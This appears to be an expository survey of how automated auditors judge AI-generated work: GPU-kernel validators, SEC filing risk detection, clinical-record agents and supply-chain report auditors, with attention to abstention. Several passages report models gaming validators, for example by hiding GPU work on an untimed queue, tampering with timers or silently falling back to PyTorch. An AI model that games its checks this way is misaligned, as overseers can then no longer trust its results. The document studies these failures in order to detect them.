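A program's output, like a screenshot, can lack the evidence an auditor needs. This often happens with GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI systems on graphics processors. Engineers now ask language models to write kernels, hoping to speed up that arithmetic. An automated auditor called a validator accepts or rejects each candidate, and developers use its verdicts to reward the model in training, choose which kernel to ship and support claims about speed.

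Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe the usual test, which runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the output is close to that of a trusted reference program. They applied stricter checks to 2,638 kernels that one public system had accepted, and 62.1% failed at least one. The most common failure was returning an ordinary number where the reference returned an infinity or an invalid value.

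Even a perfect output doesn't show that a candidate did the computation itself, because it can hand the whole computation to an existing library and return the library's answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* and found that much of their apparent pass rate came from falling back on PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

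In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) audited six existing validators. They built a slower and stricter auditor, ran it on 716 records (each a candidate kernel paired with a task and a reference), and compared its verdicts with those of the validators. Unlike the validators, their auditor can answer "inconclusive".

### Output, implementation and timing

The audit has three axes, and a kernel must pass all of them. To check for correct output, the audit compares the kernel with the reference on a range of valid inputs and calls the kernel several times in a row. One kernel gave the right answer on the first call but wrong answers on the second and third, so a single call would have missed the error.

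To check for permitted implementation, the audit looks for library calls that the task's contract forbids. It replaces the result of a suspicious call with random noise, and if the kernel's final output changes, the kernel depends on the library. A separate check records what runs on the GPU and compares it with a list of known library kernels. In one case, a candidate's own code failed to compile and it silently used PyTorch instead. Adding noise to PyTorch's result greatly changed the output, so the candidate failed the check, although three of the six validators had accepted it.

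A timing is valid only if it covers all the work. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on training a model to write faster kernels, reports that 82 of 250 generated programs moved work to a queue that the timer did not measure, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming its tests, including 134 that tampered with functions such as the timer. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) strengthened the tests and the speed baseline, then had two language models review the 453 kernels that still looked faster. The review confirmed six remaining hacks.

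Li and colleagues found no timing violations in their 716 records. This is weak evidence that there were none, because their check missed a test kernel they had built to hide work on an unwatched queue.

### Why a broken test cannot convict

The audit combines the axes with a simple rule:

$$
\text{result} =
\begin{cases}
\text{FAIL} & \text{if any axis fails,}\\
\text{INCONCLUSIVE} & \text{if none fails but at least one is unresolved,}\\
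\text{PASS} & \text{if all three pass.}
\end{cases}
$$

One proven violation is enough to fail a kernel, even if the other tests never finished. In the final results, 140 of the kernels that failed also had at least one unresolved axis. Clearing a kernel takes more evidence, because any unresolved axis could contain a violation.

A timeout or crash leaves an axis unresolved and never counts as a failure, because the kernel may not be at fault. There were 445 unresolved axes across 286 records. In 160 of these cases the problem was in the reference, which, for example, produced invalid numbers or offered no usable standard of accuracy. Another 18 came from a shortage of GPU memory. Only 77 came from a candidate that was missing, had a syntax error or would not build. A broken build was not enough to fail a candidate either. Of 46 candidates from *CUDA-L1* that would not build, the audit failed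 17 on implementation, and only after running their PyTorch fallback and observing that the library did the computation.

The six existing validators can only accept or reject, so a kernel they cannot evaluate counts as rejected in the comparison. Shah and Shrestha are more careful and mark a test "not applicable", without counting it against the candidate, if the reference itself cannot run the input.

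*VulnSAGE* (2026) applies a similar principle to warnings about security bugs. A language model argues that a warning is real or a false alarm and cites facts about the program, such as which function receives a value. Software then checks every citation. If one fails, the software discards that argument but doesn't treat the failure as evidence for the opposite conclusion. If no argument survives, the verdict is "uncertain".

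Li and colleagues also withhold a certificate in some cases where all three axes pass. In one task, the reference always returned zero, and a candidate kernel simply stored a zero and returned it. The candidate had passed all 16 output tests in one run, but a guard against such degenerate tasks stopped the certifying run, so the result was inconclusive and the kernel was not certified. Human reviewers later found that a fresh copy of the kernel returned nothing, a defect the audit had missed.

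### What people found in each group

Of the 716 records, 172 passed, 397 failed and 147 (20.5%) were inconclusive. Implementation failures were the most common, with 313 against 118 for output. But many of those implementation failures depend on a strict contract that Li and colleagues chose, which requires a candidate to do its core computation without a library. The instructions for the two largest kernel collections contained no general ban on library use.

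To test the audit, two annotators reviewed 120 records without seeing its verdicts. They inspected the code and the results of fresh runs, and a third person settled their disagreements on 29 records. The sample over-represented some groups, so Li and colleagues weighted the results to match the full set. The audit's sensitivity, or recall, was 0.964, and its specificity was 0.626. Where both the audit and the reviewers reached a verdict, the audit therefore failed about 37% of the kernels that the reviewers considered sound.

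Part of this gap is a disagreement about policy. The reviewers allowed library use if the candidate declared it. The audit failed one handwritten kernel in which library code took 99.6% of the GPU time, but both reviewers called it clean because its description said that the matrix multiplications were unchanged. Li and colleagues report seven such disagreements. A company that allows declared library use would find the audit's failures much less reliable than would a company that forbids library use.

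The high recall also leaves out the inconclusive records. The reviewers examined 19 of these and found eight defective, eight clean and three that they could not label. After weighting, an estimated 39.5% of the inconclusive records were defective, with a 95% interval of 29.3% to 57.8%. The figure would be higher if any of the unlabelled kernels were defective. (It has nothing to do with a 39.5% in Shah and Shrestha, which is the share of kernels that failed their exact-match checks.)

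The weighted estimates allow a rough calculation for the whole set:

| Audit result | Records | Estimated share defective | Estimated defective records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL | 397 | 76.3% | 303 |
| INCONCLUSIVE | 147 | 39.5% | 58 |
| PASS | 172 | 6.6% | 11 |

The last column, derived from the other two, implies that the audit's FAIL verdicts catch about 303 of 372 defective kernels, or 81%, rather than 96.4%. An inconclusive kernel is about six times as likely to be defective as one that passed, so treating it as a pass would be a serious mistake. But it is no more likely to be defective than a kernel picked at random, since about 52% of the whole set is defective. An inconclusive result therefore gives little information about the kernel itself, like the abstentions of the software company in the earlier example.

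### Abstentions with different causes

Other audits abstain on very different sets of cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests EVIDENT, a system that filters warnings about drivers in the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system, not a GPU kernel). A language model writes a small program that exercises the suspicious code, and a conventional analyser then determines whether the reported error can occur. If the program fails validation or the analyser times out, the warning is unresolved and stays on the list for a person to inspect.

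The test set had 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs. For comparison, the researchers had Codex, a coding agent, read the source code and decide for itself whether to dismiss a warning, keep it or abstain.

| System | Warnings left unresolved | Real bugs among them |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| EVIDENT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 1 |
| EVIDENT with GLM-5.1 | 23 | 2 |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 3 |
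| Codex | 1 | 1 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 4 | 4 |

Most of the warnings EVIDENT left unresolved were false alarms. Across the four models, six of 85 unresolved results (7%) were real bugs, compared with 20% of all the warnings. Weaker models left more warnings unresolved because they more often failed to build a valid test program, so those extra abstentions reflect the model's ability more than the warning itself. Codex abstained on five warnings because it judged the evidence insufficient, and all five were real bugs. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but dismissing them automatically would have missed real bugs. EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 dismissed 102 false alarms and no real bugs, while the standard Codex dismissed 124 false alarms and 18 real bugs.

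The abstention rate alone does not show any of this. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends measuring whether errors are concentrated among the cases a model declines. An organisation whose auditor abstains for several reasons should measure this separately for each reason.

### Best and worst cases for unresolved items

Until someone has checked the abstentions, an organisation can still work out how much they could change an error rate. Li and colleagues do this for false accepts, the kernels that a validator accepts and their audit fails. Suppose a validator accepted $b$ kernels on which the audit reached a verdict, $a$ of which failed, and another $u$ kernels on which the audit was inconclusive. If all the inconclusive kernels are sound, the false-accept rate is as low as possible, and if all are defective, it is as high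 as possible:

$$\frac{a}{b+u} \;\le\; \text{false-accept rate} \;\le\; \frac{a+u}{b+u}.$$

In the two main collections, the validator of the benchmark KernelBench accepted 338 kernels. The audit could decide 291 of them, and 203 of those (69.8%) failed. The other 47 were inconclusive. The failure rate across all 338 is 60.1% (203/338) if the inconclusive kernels are counted as passes and 74.0% (250/338) if they are counted as failures.

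The width of the range is $u/(b+u)$, the share of accepted kernels that the audit left undecided. Of the *CUDA-L1* kernels that the validator CUDA-Agent accepted, the audit could decide 23, and all 23 failed. The other 17 were inconclusive, so the true false-accept rate could be anywhere from 57.5% to 100%. Across both collections, the ranges for all six validators overlap, so the unresolved kernels alone could change which validator looks best.

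Stahlmann and colleagues warn that filling in every unresolved result with one fixed value makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Reporting both ends of the range avoids this, but the range covers only missing verdicts and assumes that the existing ones are right. When Li and colleagues used the human labels instead, they estimated that 47.0% of the kernels KernelBench had accepted were defective, well below the supposed best case of 60.1%. The same was true of the other five validators. Much of the audit's uncertainty came from the verdicts it did give, which changing the assumptions about abstentions could not reveal.

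### The precision cost of blocking abstentions

The human review also allows a comparison of defaults on one axis. For 114 kernels, the reviewers could tell whether the candidate had used a library without declaring it, and 34 had. The audit's implementation check flagged 43 kernels, 29 of them correctly, and abstained on 14, including three violations.

Li and colleagues compared this check with a simpler screen adapted from Yang and colleagues. The screen flags a candidate if its own kernels account for 50% or less of the total running time. The precision and recall figures below are calculated from the published counts.

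| Check and default | Kernels stopped | Precision | Recall | Sound kernels stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, abstentions pass | 43 | 29/43 = 67.4% | 29/34 = 85.3% | 14 |
| Audit, abstentions blocked | 57 | 32/57 = 56.1% | 32/34 = 94.1% | 25 |
| Screen, abstentions pass | 81 | 33/81 = 40.7% | 33/34 = 97.1% | 48 |
| Screen, abstentions blocked | 87 | 34/87 = 39.1% | 34/34 = 100% | 53 |

Blocking the kernels on which the audit abstains stops three more violations but also 11 more sound kernels, which lowers precision by 11 percentage points. The previous section assigned a penalty of 10 to a false block, 100 to a miss and 2 to a referral to a perfect reviewer. With those values, the total penalty would be 300 for letting the 14 kernels through, 110 for blocking them and 28 for reviewing them.

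Even when its abstentions are treated as blocks, the audit is more precise than the screen. It catches one fewer violation than the screen does when the screen's abstentions pass, but it stops about half as many sound kernels. The screen often goes wrong because total running time includes work outside the kernel. In one sound candidate, the kernel took 2.84 of 7.17 microseconds, about 40%, so the screen flagged it. A low share is a reason to look more closely, but it is poor grounds for blocking a kernel by itself.

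These differences are less exact than the table suggests. The two annotators agreed on library use in only 80% of the 120 reviewed records, so a gap of one or two violations means little.

### What happens when the audit decides what ships

Li and colleagues also tested the audit as a gate, using 232 programming tasks with five candidates each. For each task, two candidates came from published collections and three were mostly written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each existing validator delivered the first candidate it accepted, in a fixed order. The audit gate delivered the fastest eligible candidate if it had a trustworthy timing and otherwise the first eligible one. If no candidate qualified, it delivered nothing. People then judged whether the delivered kernels were unsafe, meaning they had wrong output, undeclared library use or dishonest timing.

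| Gate | Tasks with a delivery | Unsafe share of deliveries | Safe deliveries (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 15.1% | 79 |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 29.9% | 117 |
| DeepReinforce | 171 (73.7%) | 30.4% | 119 |
| robust-kbench | 173 (74.6%) | 40.5% | 103 |
| KernelBench | 183 (78.9%) | 35.0% | 119 |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 34.8% | 137 |
| Audit | 62 (26.7%) | 1.6–3.2% | 60–61 |

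The audit reports its unsafe share as a range because one of the 62 deliveries was unsafe and another had no human label. The unsafe delivery had a PASS certificate despite using an undeclared library.

The comparison did not hold coverage equal, and the existing validators give no confidence score that could be used to select their 62 most reliable kernels. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from delivering fewer kernels.

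Li and colleagues ran no new GPU tests for this comparison. They reused complete records from the main audit for 204 of the 1,160 candidates and evidence from an earlier study for the other 956. Some of that earlier evidence lacked checks that the current audit requires, so the experiment did not test the full audit on every candidate.

The audit failed 187 candidates for proven violations and was inconclusive on 789, or 68%, for lack of evidence. Better test equipment or references might therefore raise coverage without changing the standard for passing.

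Compared with CUDA-Agent, the audit delivers 18 or 19 fewer safe kernels and 12 or 13 fewer unsafe ones. The stricter gate is therefore worth using if delivering an unsafe kernel does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as failing to deliver a safe one. The threshold is lower against the other five validators. This calculation leaves out the audit's running time, which appears to be several times longer than that of the existing checks.

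It also counts a safe kernel as useful even if it is slow. The audit gate delivered a kernel with a credible speedup over the reference on only six of the 232 tasks. Many timings were missing or too unstable to use, so the true number could be higher. In the main audit, Li and colleagues withheld 394 of 577 speedup figures, mostly because the reference's running time varied too much between runs. They left the kernels' certificates unchanged, since unreliable timing is not evidence that a kernel is defective.

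## Whether models decline when they should, in audits of company filings and medical records

Accountants have formal rules for declining to give a verdict. When a firm audits a company's annual accounts, its report must either give an opinion or state that the auditor cannot give one. *AS 3105*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers every report that falls short of a clean opinion. The auditor gives a qualified opinion after finding the accounts fair except for a named matter, and an adverse opinion after finding that they are not fair. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor gives no opinion because the audit did not go far enough to support one.

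In the standard's example of an adverse opinion, a company values its property at appraised prices although the accounting rules require cost. The auditor knows what is wrong and must give the reasons for the opinion and, where practicable, the effect on the accounts. In the example of a disclaimer, a company never counted its inventory and no longer has the records for its older property, so the auditor cannot determine whether its accounts are right.

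IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the international standard as published by South Africa's audit regulator, separates accounts that the evidence shows to be misstated from accounts for which the auditor could not get enough evidence. An auditor who believes that the accounts materially break the rules may not disclaim an opinion instead of saying so. If the client has significantly restricted the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, so a client can't earn a clean opinion by withholding evidence.

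The PCAOB also tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the procedures they performed or give opinions on individual items, since either could overshadow the disclaimer. A software report that lists 20 passed checks under "no verdict" could likewise lead readers to overlook the missing verdict.

Auditors disclaim an opinion when they could not get evidence that exists or once existed. Uncertainty about the future is not a reason to disclaim. If a company faces a lawsuit, nobody can have conclusive evidence of the outcome yet, so the auditor checks only whether the evidence that should exist now supports the company's estimate.

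### Flagging a filing only on quoted evidence

*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) trains a small language model to detect nine kinds of audit risk in the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These risks include weak internal controls and doubt about the company's survival. The model receives only text filed before any enforcement action.

A later enforcement action shows that a filing deserved a closer look, but the filing itself may have contained no sign of trouble. Keywords are unreliable too. The phrase "material weakness" can describe a current problem, a problem that the company has fixed, or boilerplate. Liu and Chen therefore put every candidate passage through an evidence gate, once for each kind of risk. The gate is a product of four factors:

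$$\text{gate} = q \times s \times v \times (1 - z).$$

Each factor is 0 or 1. The factor $q$ is 1 if the quotation is exact, $s$ is 1 if it comes from a suitable section and context, and $v$ is 1 if it supports that particular risk. For $z$, a 1 marks a failure, meaning the passage describes only the past or a completed repair. A single failure makes the product zero.

A filing counts as positive in the training data only if at least one passage gets through the gate. Otherwise its label is "abstain", with an empty list of findings, even if the SEC later acted against the company. The model learned first from these labels, then through reinforcement learning with a reward that penalised both unsupported and missed findings.

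The label "abstain" covers both sound companies and companies with problems that their filings don't reveal, which an accountant would have to distinguish. When the model is confident in "abstain", the system closes the filing as an automatic negative, which is a pass by the definitions used so far. The real abstentions come from a separate routing step.

To route filings, Liu and Chen score each one by comparing how likely the model is to report a finding with how likely it is to abstain. They calibrate this score on 99 filings they had set aside. They then use conformal calibration, a family of methods that SCOPE also uses, to find the set of answers that remain plausible. If only "positive" remains and every finding has evidence that passes the gate, the filing is automatically marked positive. If only "negative" remains and the output is valid and empty, it is automatically marked negative.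 All other filings go to a person.

The system decided 258 of 310 test filings from companies that the model had never seen, and referred the other 52. Five of those 258 decisions were wrong, a selective risk of 1.94%. All 182 automatic negatives were right, so the five errors must be among the 76 automatic positives. Before routing, the model had three misses and a recall of 96.8%, which implies that 94 of the filings contained a supported risk. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

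| Route | Filings | Supported risk | No supported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic positive | 76 | 71 | 5 |
| Automatic negative | 182 | 0 | 182 |
| Sent to a person | 52 | 23 | 29 |
| All | 310 | 94 | 216 |

Referral did not improve the precision of the flags, which was 93.8% when the model had to decide every filing (91 of 97 flags) and 93.4% among the automatic positives (71 of 76). Its benefit was that no missed risk ended up among the automatic negatives. With the penalties used earlier (10 for a false block, 100 for a miss and 2 for a referral to a perfect reviewer), the total would be 360 for deciding every filing and 154 for routing. The referred filings were also worth a person's time, since 44% contained a supported risk, compared with 30% of all the filings.

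These results depend on what counts as a supported risk. Liu and Chen built the labels from a rulebook, and the same evidence gate checks the model's findings, so the test measures how well the model learned the rulebook. An experienced auditor might disagree with the labels. This also limits the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model that found 53.2% of the risks but had no training on the rulebook.

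### Why 1.94% did not earn a certificate

Liu and Chen keep the routing rule separate from any guarantee about it. They fixed the rule before opening the test set, and it runs with or without a certificate. A certificate also requires a statistical upper bound on how often the system wrongly admits a finding. The bound failed, so they issued no certificate and reported the routing figures only as diagnostics. They call this fail-closed, but the missing certificate only prevents them from claiming a guarantee, and the filings still go through.

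They give neither the bound's value nor the threshold it had to meet. The Clopper–Pearson bound from *Trust or Escalate* shows how a record this good can fail.

| Record | Observed error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in 258 automatic decisions | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 5 errors in 76 automatic positives | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| 0 errors in 24 automatic positives | 0% | 11.7% |

The first row uses every automatic decision in the test, including 182 correct negatives. Those negatives provide no evidence about how often a positive is wrong, so a bound on wrongly admitted findings has to use something like the second row. The certificate was also supposed to rest on the 99 calibration filings. If the system routed those filings the way it routed the test set, about 24 were automatic positives. Even if all 24 were correct, the true error rate could still be 11.7%.

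To certify an error rate below 5% at this confidence level, the system would need at least 59 automatic positives with no errors. To certify a rate below 2%, it would need at least 149. If the true rate is near the 6.6% seen in the test, more data would only confirm that the system misses a 5% target.

### Two ways for a medical record to be inconclusive

VERA-8B gives the same label to a clean filing and an uninformative one. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can tell these cases apart in hospital records and identify why a record is inconclusive. Clinicians helped write 25 audit questions, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients from one American hospital, for 750 cases. An agent searches the patient's record and answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous".

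One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, as shown by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The answer is "yes" if even one reading is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. The answer is "no" only if the record has at least two readings in the 48 hours, all below these thresholds, because a single low reading could miss the peak. With fewer readings and no such rise, the answer is "lack of data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the answer is "medically ambiguous" because the readings no longer reflect how well the patient's own kidneys work.

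As in the GPU-kernel audit, one piece of evidence can establish a problem, but clearing the item requires a complete check. Another question is whether a patient had a CT or MRI scan. If the list of orders for the stay is complete and contains no such scan, that absence counts as evidence and the right answer is "no". If someone ordered a scan and then cancelled it, and no report confirms what happened, the right answer is "lack of data".

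The reference answers are imperfect. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged every case using the full decision rules, which the tested agents did not see. They agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. All three differed on the remaining 11, which clinicians decided. When clinicians reviewed a sample, they agreed with the reference in all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of 24 split ones. If those rates hold across all the cases, about 46 of the 750 reference answers are wrong. The clinicians worked from the models' reports, not the raw records, so they could have missed an error common to all three. On a smaller set of cases, two clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time.

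### Declining often enough, but on the wrong cases

Chatrath and colleagues measure two opposite mistakes. Over-commitment is the share of indeterminate cases on which an agent answers "yes" or "no". Over-abstention is the share of answerable cases on which it declines. They tested 16 systems, each combining a model with software for searching records. The published percentages imply that 150 of the cases were indeterminate and 600 answerable, and the last two columns below are based on those counts.

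| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Times it declined | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 138 | 92 (67%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 165 | 102 (62%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 132 | 87 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 185 | 118 (64%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 190 | 91 (48%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 130 | 67 (52%) |

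Over-commitment was higher than over-abstention for all 16 systems, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system declines too little. But only 150 cases were indeterminate, and seven of the systems declined more than that, including Claude Opus 5, which declined 165. These seven declined often enough but chose the wrong cases. Making them less willing to commit would send more indeterminate cases to people, but also more cases that the record already settles.

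GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer in about 82% of cases, close to VERA-8B's coverage, but about 21% of those answers were wrong. In a little under half of the errors, the case was indeterminate, and in the rest it confused "yes" with "no". When it was right to abstain, it usually identified which of the two kinds of indeterminate case it had, giving the right reason in 87 of 92 abstentions. GPT-5.5 also helped produce the reference answers, so its half-point lead over Claude Opus 5 means little.

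The share of abstentions that are justified would probably fall in ordinary use, because Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many indeterminate cases. Flags also become less precise when the problems they are meant to catch are rare. If 5% of a hospital's records were indeterminate and GPT-5.5 kept the same two error rates, only about 30% of its abstentions would be justified.

An agent can notice that evidence is missing and still answer, as happened with a patient who had cirrhosis, confusion caused by liver failure, and fluid in the abdomen. The record had to show whether the usual triggers of the confusion, including an infection of that fluid, were present or ruled out. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the reference answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them said there was no infection,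 although no test result supported this. Only GPT-5.6 Sol got credit for pointing out that the key test was missing, and it still answered "no" with 88% confidence.

The three systems that correctly abstained met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation, and their stated confidence was 0%, 50% and 95%, so their reports would give a reviewer little reason to trust the abstention. Across all the cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro over-committed least, but its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 57.9% when Chatrath and colleagues stopped counting correct answers reached through a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only to 71.3%.

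On a subset of 148 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 scored little better at its highest reasoning effort (72.3%) than at its lowest (71.6%). Repeating the audit did not reliably expose errors. Five systems tried those cases three times each, and each gave the same wrong answer every time in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. A company that referred only the cases on which repeated runs disagreed would miss these errors.

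With clearer guidance in their prompts, the agents recognised roughly three times as many of the medically ambiguous cases, but their overall accuracy stayed flat. Chatrath and colleagues withhold the exact figures because they later revised the reference answers. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the 16 systems used.

### An auditor that repeats other agents' alarms

The hospital agents could search the original records. Many automated auditors read only other agents' reports, so if they decline to accuse anyone, the reason may be what those reports contain. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to delivery at a shop. At each step an AI agent did its work and filed a report, in which it could raise an alarm and name the step where the problem began. Arslan planted a defect at one of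 the first five steps in half of the runs, and the other half were matching runs without a defect. A different model then audited the reports.

The auditor's instructions stated that there might be no defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. Arslan tested the auditor separately on several groups of runs, using two models as the agents.

| Runs | Agents | Number | Auditor named a culprit |
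|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all agents silent | Both models | 7,996 | 0% |
| Clean, at least one false alarm | GPT-4.1 Mini | 2,868 | 34.4% |
| Clean, at least one false alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 281 | 62.6% |
| Defective | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4,000 | 40.5% |
| Defective | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,999 | 40.4% |

Zero false accusations in 7,996 runs looks excellent, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is only 0.04%. But a program that merely copied the agents' alarms would have the same record on these runs. The other clean runs are the real test, because there the auditor had to reject a false alarm, and it often failed. It also named nobody in about 60% of the defective runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, it was more likely to accuse someone after a false alarm than when there was a real defect. (The defective runs include some in which no agent noticed anything, so the two groups are not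 strictly comparable.)

Arslan had earlier used a prompt stating that someone had introduced a defect. In clean runs where every agent was silent, the auditor agreed that there was a defect 62.3% of the time with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents and 83.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the neutral prompt, the figure was zero. Arslan treats this as obedience to a false premise and draws no conclusion from it about invented accusations. Anyone who writes prompts for auditors still faces this risk, because asking a model to find the bug in a change implies that there is one.

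Prompts that asserted a defect did not help the auditor find real ones. In defective runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor found the right step 38.2% of the time with the neutral prompt and 26.0% with the prompt that asserted a defect. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of prompt made no difference.

Arslan also looked for the part of the agents' reports that misled the auditor. Each alarm contained a line naming the suspected step. In defective runs where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the true step, the auditor identified it 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five possible steps. Deleting the line raised the auditor's figure to 45.2%. The auditor also declined less often without the line (26.2% instead of 34.8%), so the gain did not come from avoiding hard cases. On the same runs, an auditor with the raw documents was right 60.3% of the time.

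Stronger auditors had the same weakness. In a sample of such runs, deleting the line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

When an agent had named the true step, deleting the line lowered the first auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. With gains and losses of this size, removing the line is worthwhile if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about 26% of the time. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, the gain was even larger and there was no clear loss. A company could estimate its agents' reliability on past cases before deciding what the auditor should see.

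### Scoring rules that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute models' guessing partly to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining, and the tenth gives partial credit.

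Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of one point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points above 90%. For 75% the formula gives a penalty of three points, although the paper prints two. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because a model cannot otherwise know how cautious to be.

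This is Chow's cost rule expressed as a test score. With the figures given earlier, an auditor should block an item only if it is more than 80% sure of a defect, which corresponds to a penalty of four points for a wrong answer. It should pass an item only if it is more than 98% sure the item is sound, which corresponds to a penalty of 49 points. An audit benchmark with a single penalty for all errors would therefore set the wrong confidence threshold for at least one of the two verdicts.

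Adding "indeterminate" to the list of answers does not remove the incentive to guess. Suppose an agent in *CliniCARE-Bench* assigns a 45% probability to "yes", 40% to "lack of data" and 15% to "no". It maximises its expected accuracy by answering "yes", even though that answer is more likely wrong than right. Some over-commitment may therefore be a sensible response to the scoring, which is a good reason to report it separately from accuracy, as Chatrath and colleagues do.

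The argument explains why guessing raises a model's score, but Kalai and colleagues do not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guesses less. Other evidence is mixed. VERA-8B learned to give an empty answer when the evidence was insufficient, but only within one narrow task. Changing the reward for abstaining made little difference in TruthRL.

Cautious wording is a poor substitute for an explicit refusal. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but a reader who discarded them all would still be left with answers that were wrong 40.2% of the time. When a question left out information needed to identify its subject, models that answered usually picked a subject without saying so. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or noted the missing information.

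*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models declined to answer when they should, using questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Among these models, which are now old, larger ones were little better at declining, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it.

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because these percentages leave out questions answered correctly, they are not the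 share of all a model's answers that are wrong.

A leading model can evidently avoid frequent guessing. But *AbstentionBench* and AA-Omniscience consist of questions, not audits. To decline a factual question, a model has to recognise that it doesn't know something. With the liver patient, an agent had to notice that one test result was missing from a record of many pages, and then base its verdict on that gap. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the gap but didn't base its verdict on it, so a low guessing rate on factual questions is weak evidence that a model will decline properly in an audit.

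## Blocking and advisory findings in CrossAudit, an AI auditor of code and science

In CrossAudit, a system for checking software and research that AI agents produce, the model reports only findings, and ordinary code works out the verdict. This guards against a model that notices a gap but ignores it in its verdict. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) sets out the system's rules, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measures how well its auditor performs. Zhaohe Dong co-wrote the first paper and is the only author of the second, so the evidence about CrossAudit comes from one of its designers. An AI agent, Claude, designed, ran and analysed the second paper's studies under Dong's direction.

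### From findings to a verdict

An AI agent called the generator commits a set of files, such as a program or a report of results. Scripts check the files first. For scientific work, these checks include whether every quantity has a unit and whether every number in a report matches the passage it cites. A language model then reads the files and grades each problem it finds as BLOCKER or ADVISORY.

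In Dong and Chen's CrossAudit, a failed deterministic check stops the work regardless of the model's findings. If the checks pass but the model reports a BLOCKER, the project's settings determine whether the work stops or goes to a person. CrossAudit records ADVISORY findings but doesn't stop the work for them. By default, the generator gets three rounds to revise blocked work, and anything still blocked after that goes to a person.

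CrossAudit reserves BLOCKER for objective defects, such as a missing source or a contradiction between two files, and ADVISORY for matters of judgement, such as style. The model may block work only by citing a BLOCKER-grade rule from a human-written rulebook. A report that cites no rule counts as an auditor failure, so the case goes to a person even if a script has already stopped the work. CrossAudit treats missing evidence as a finding, never as a pass.

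Models tend to favour their own output, so the audit does not run if the project's settings name the same vendor for the generator and the auditor. If the settings don't name the generator's vendor, the audit runs but records that it could not confirm independence.

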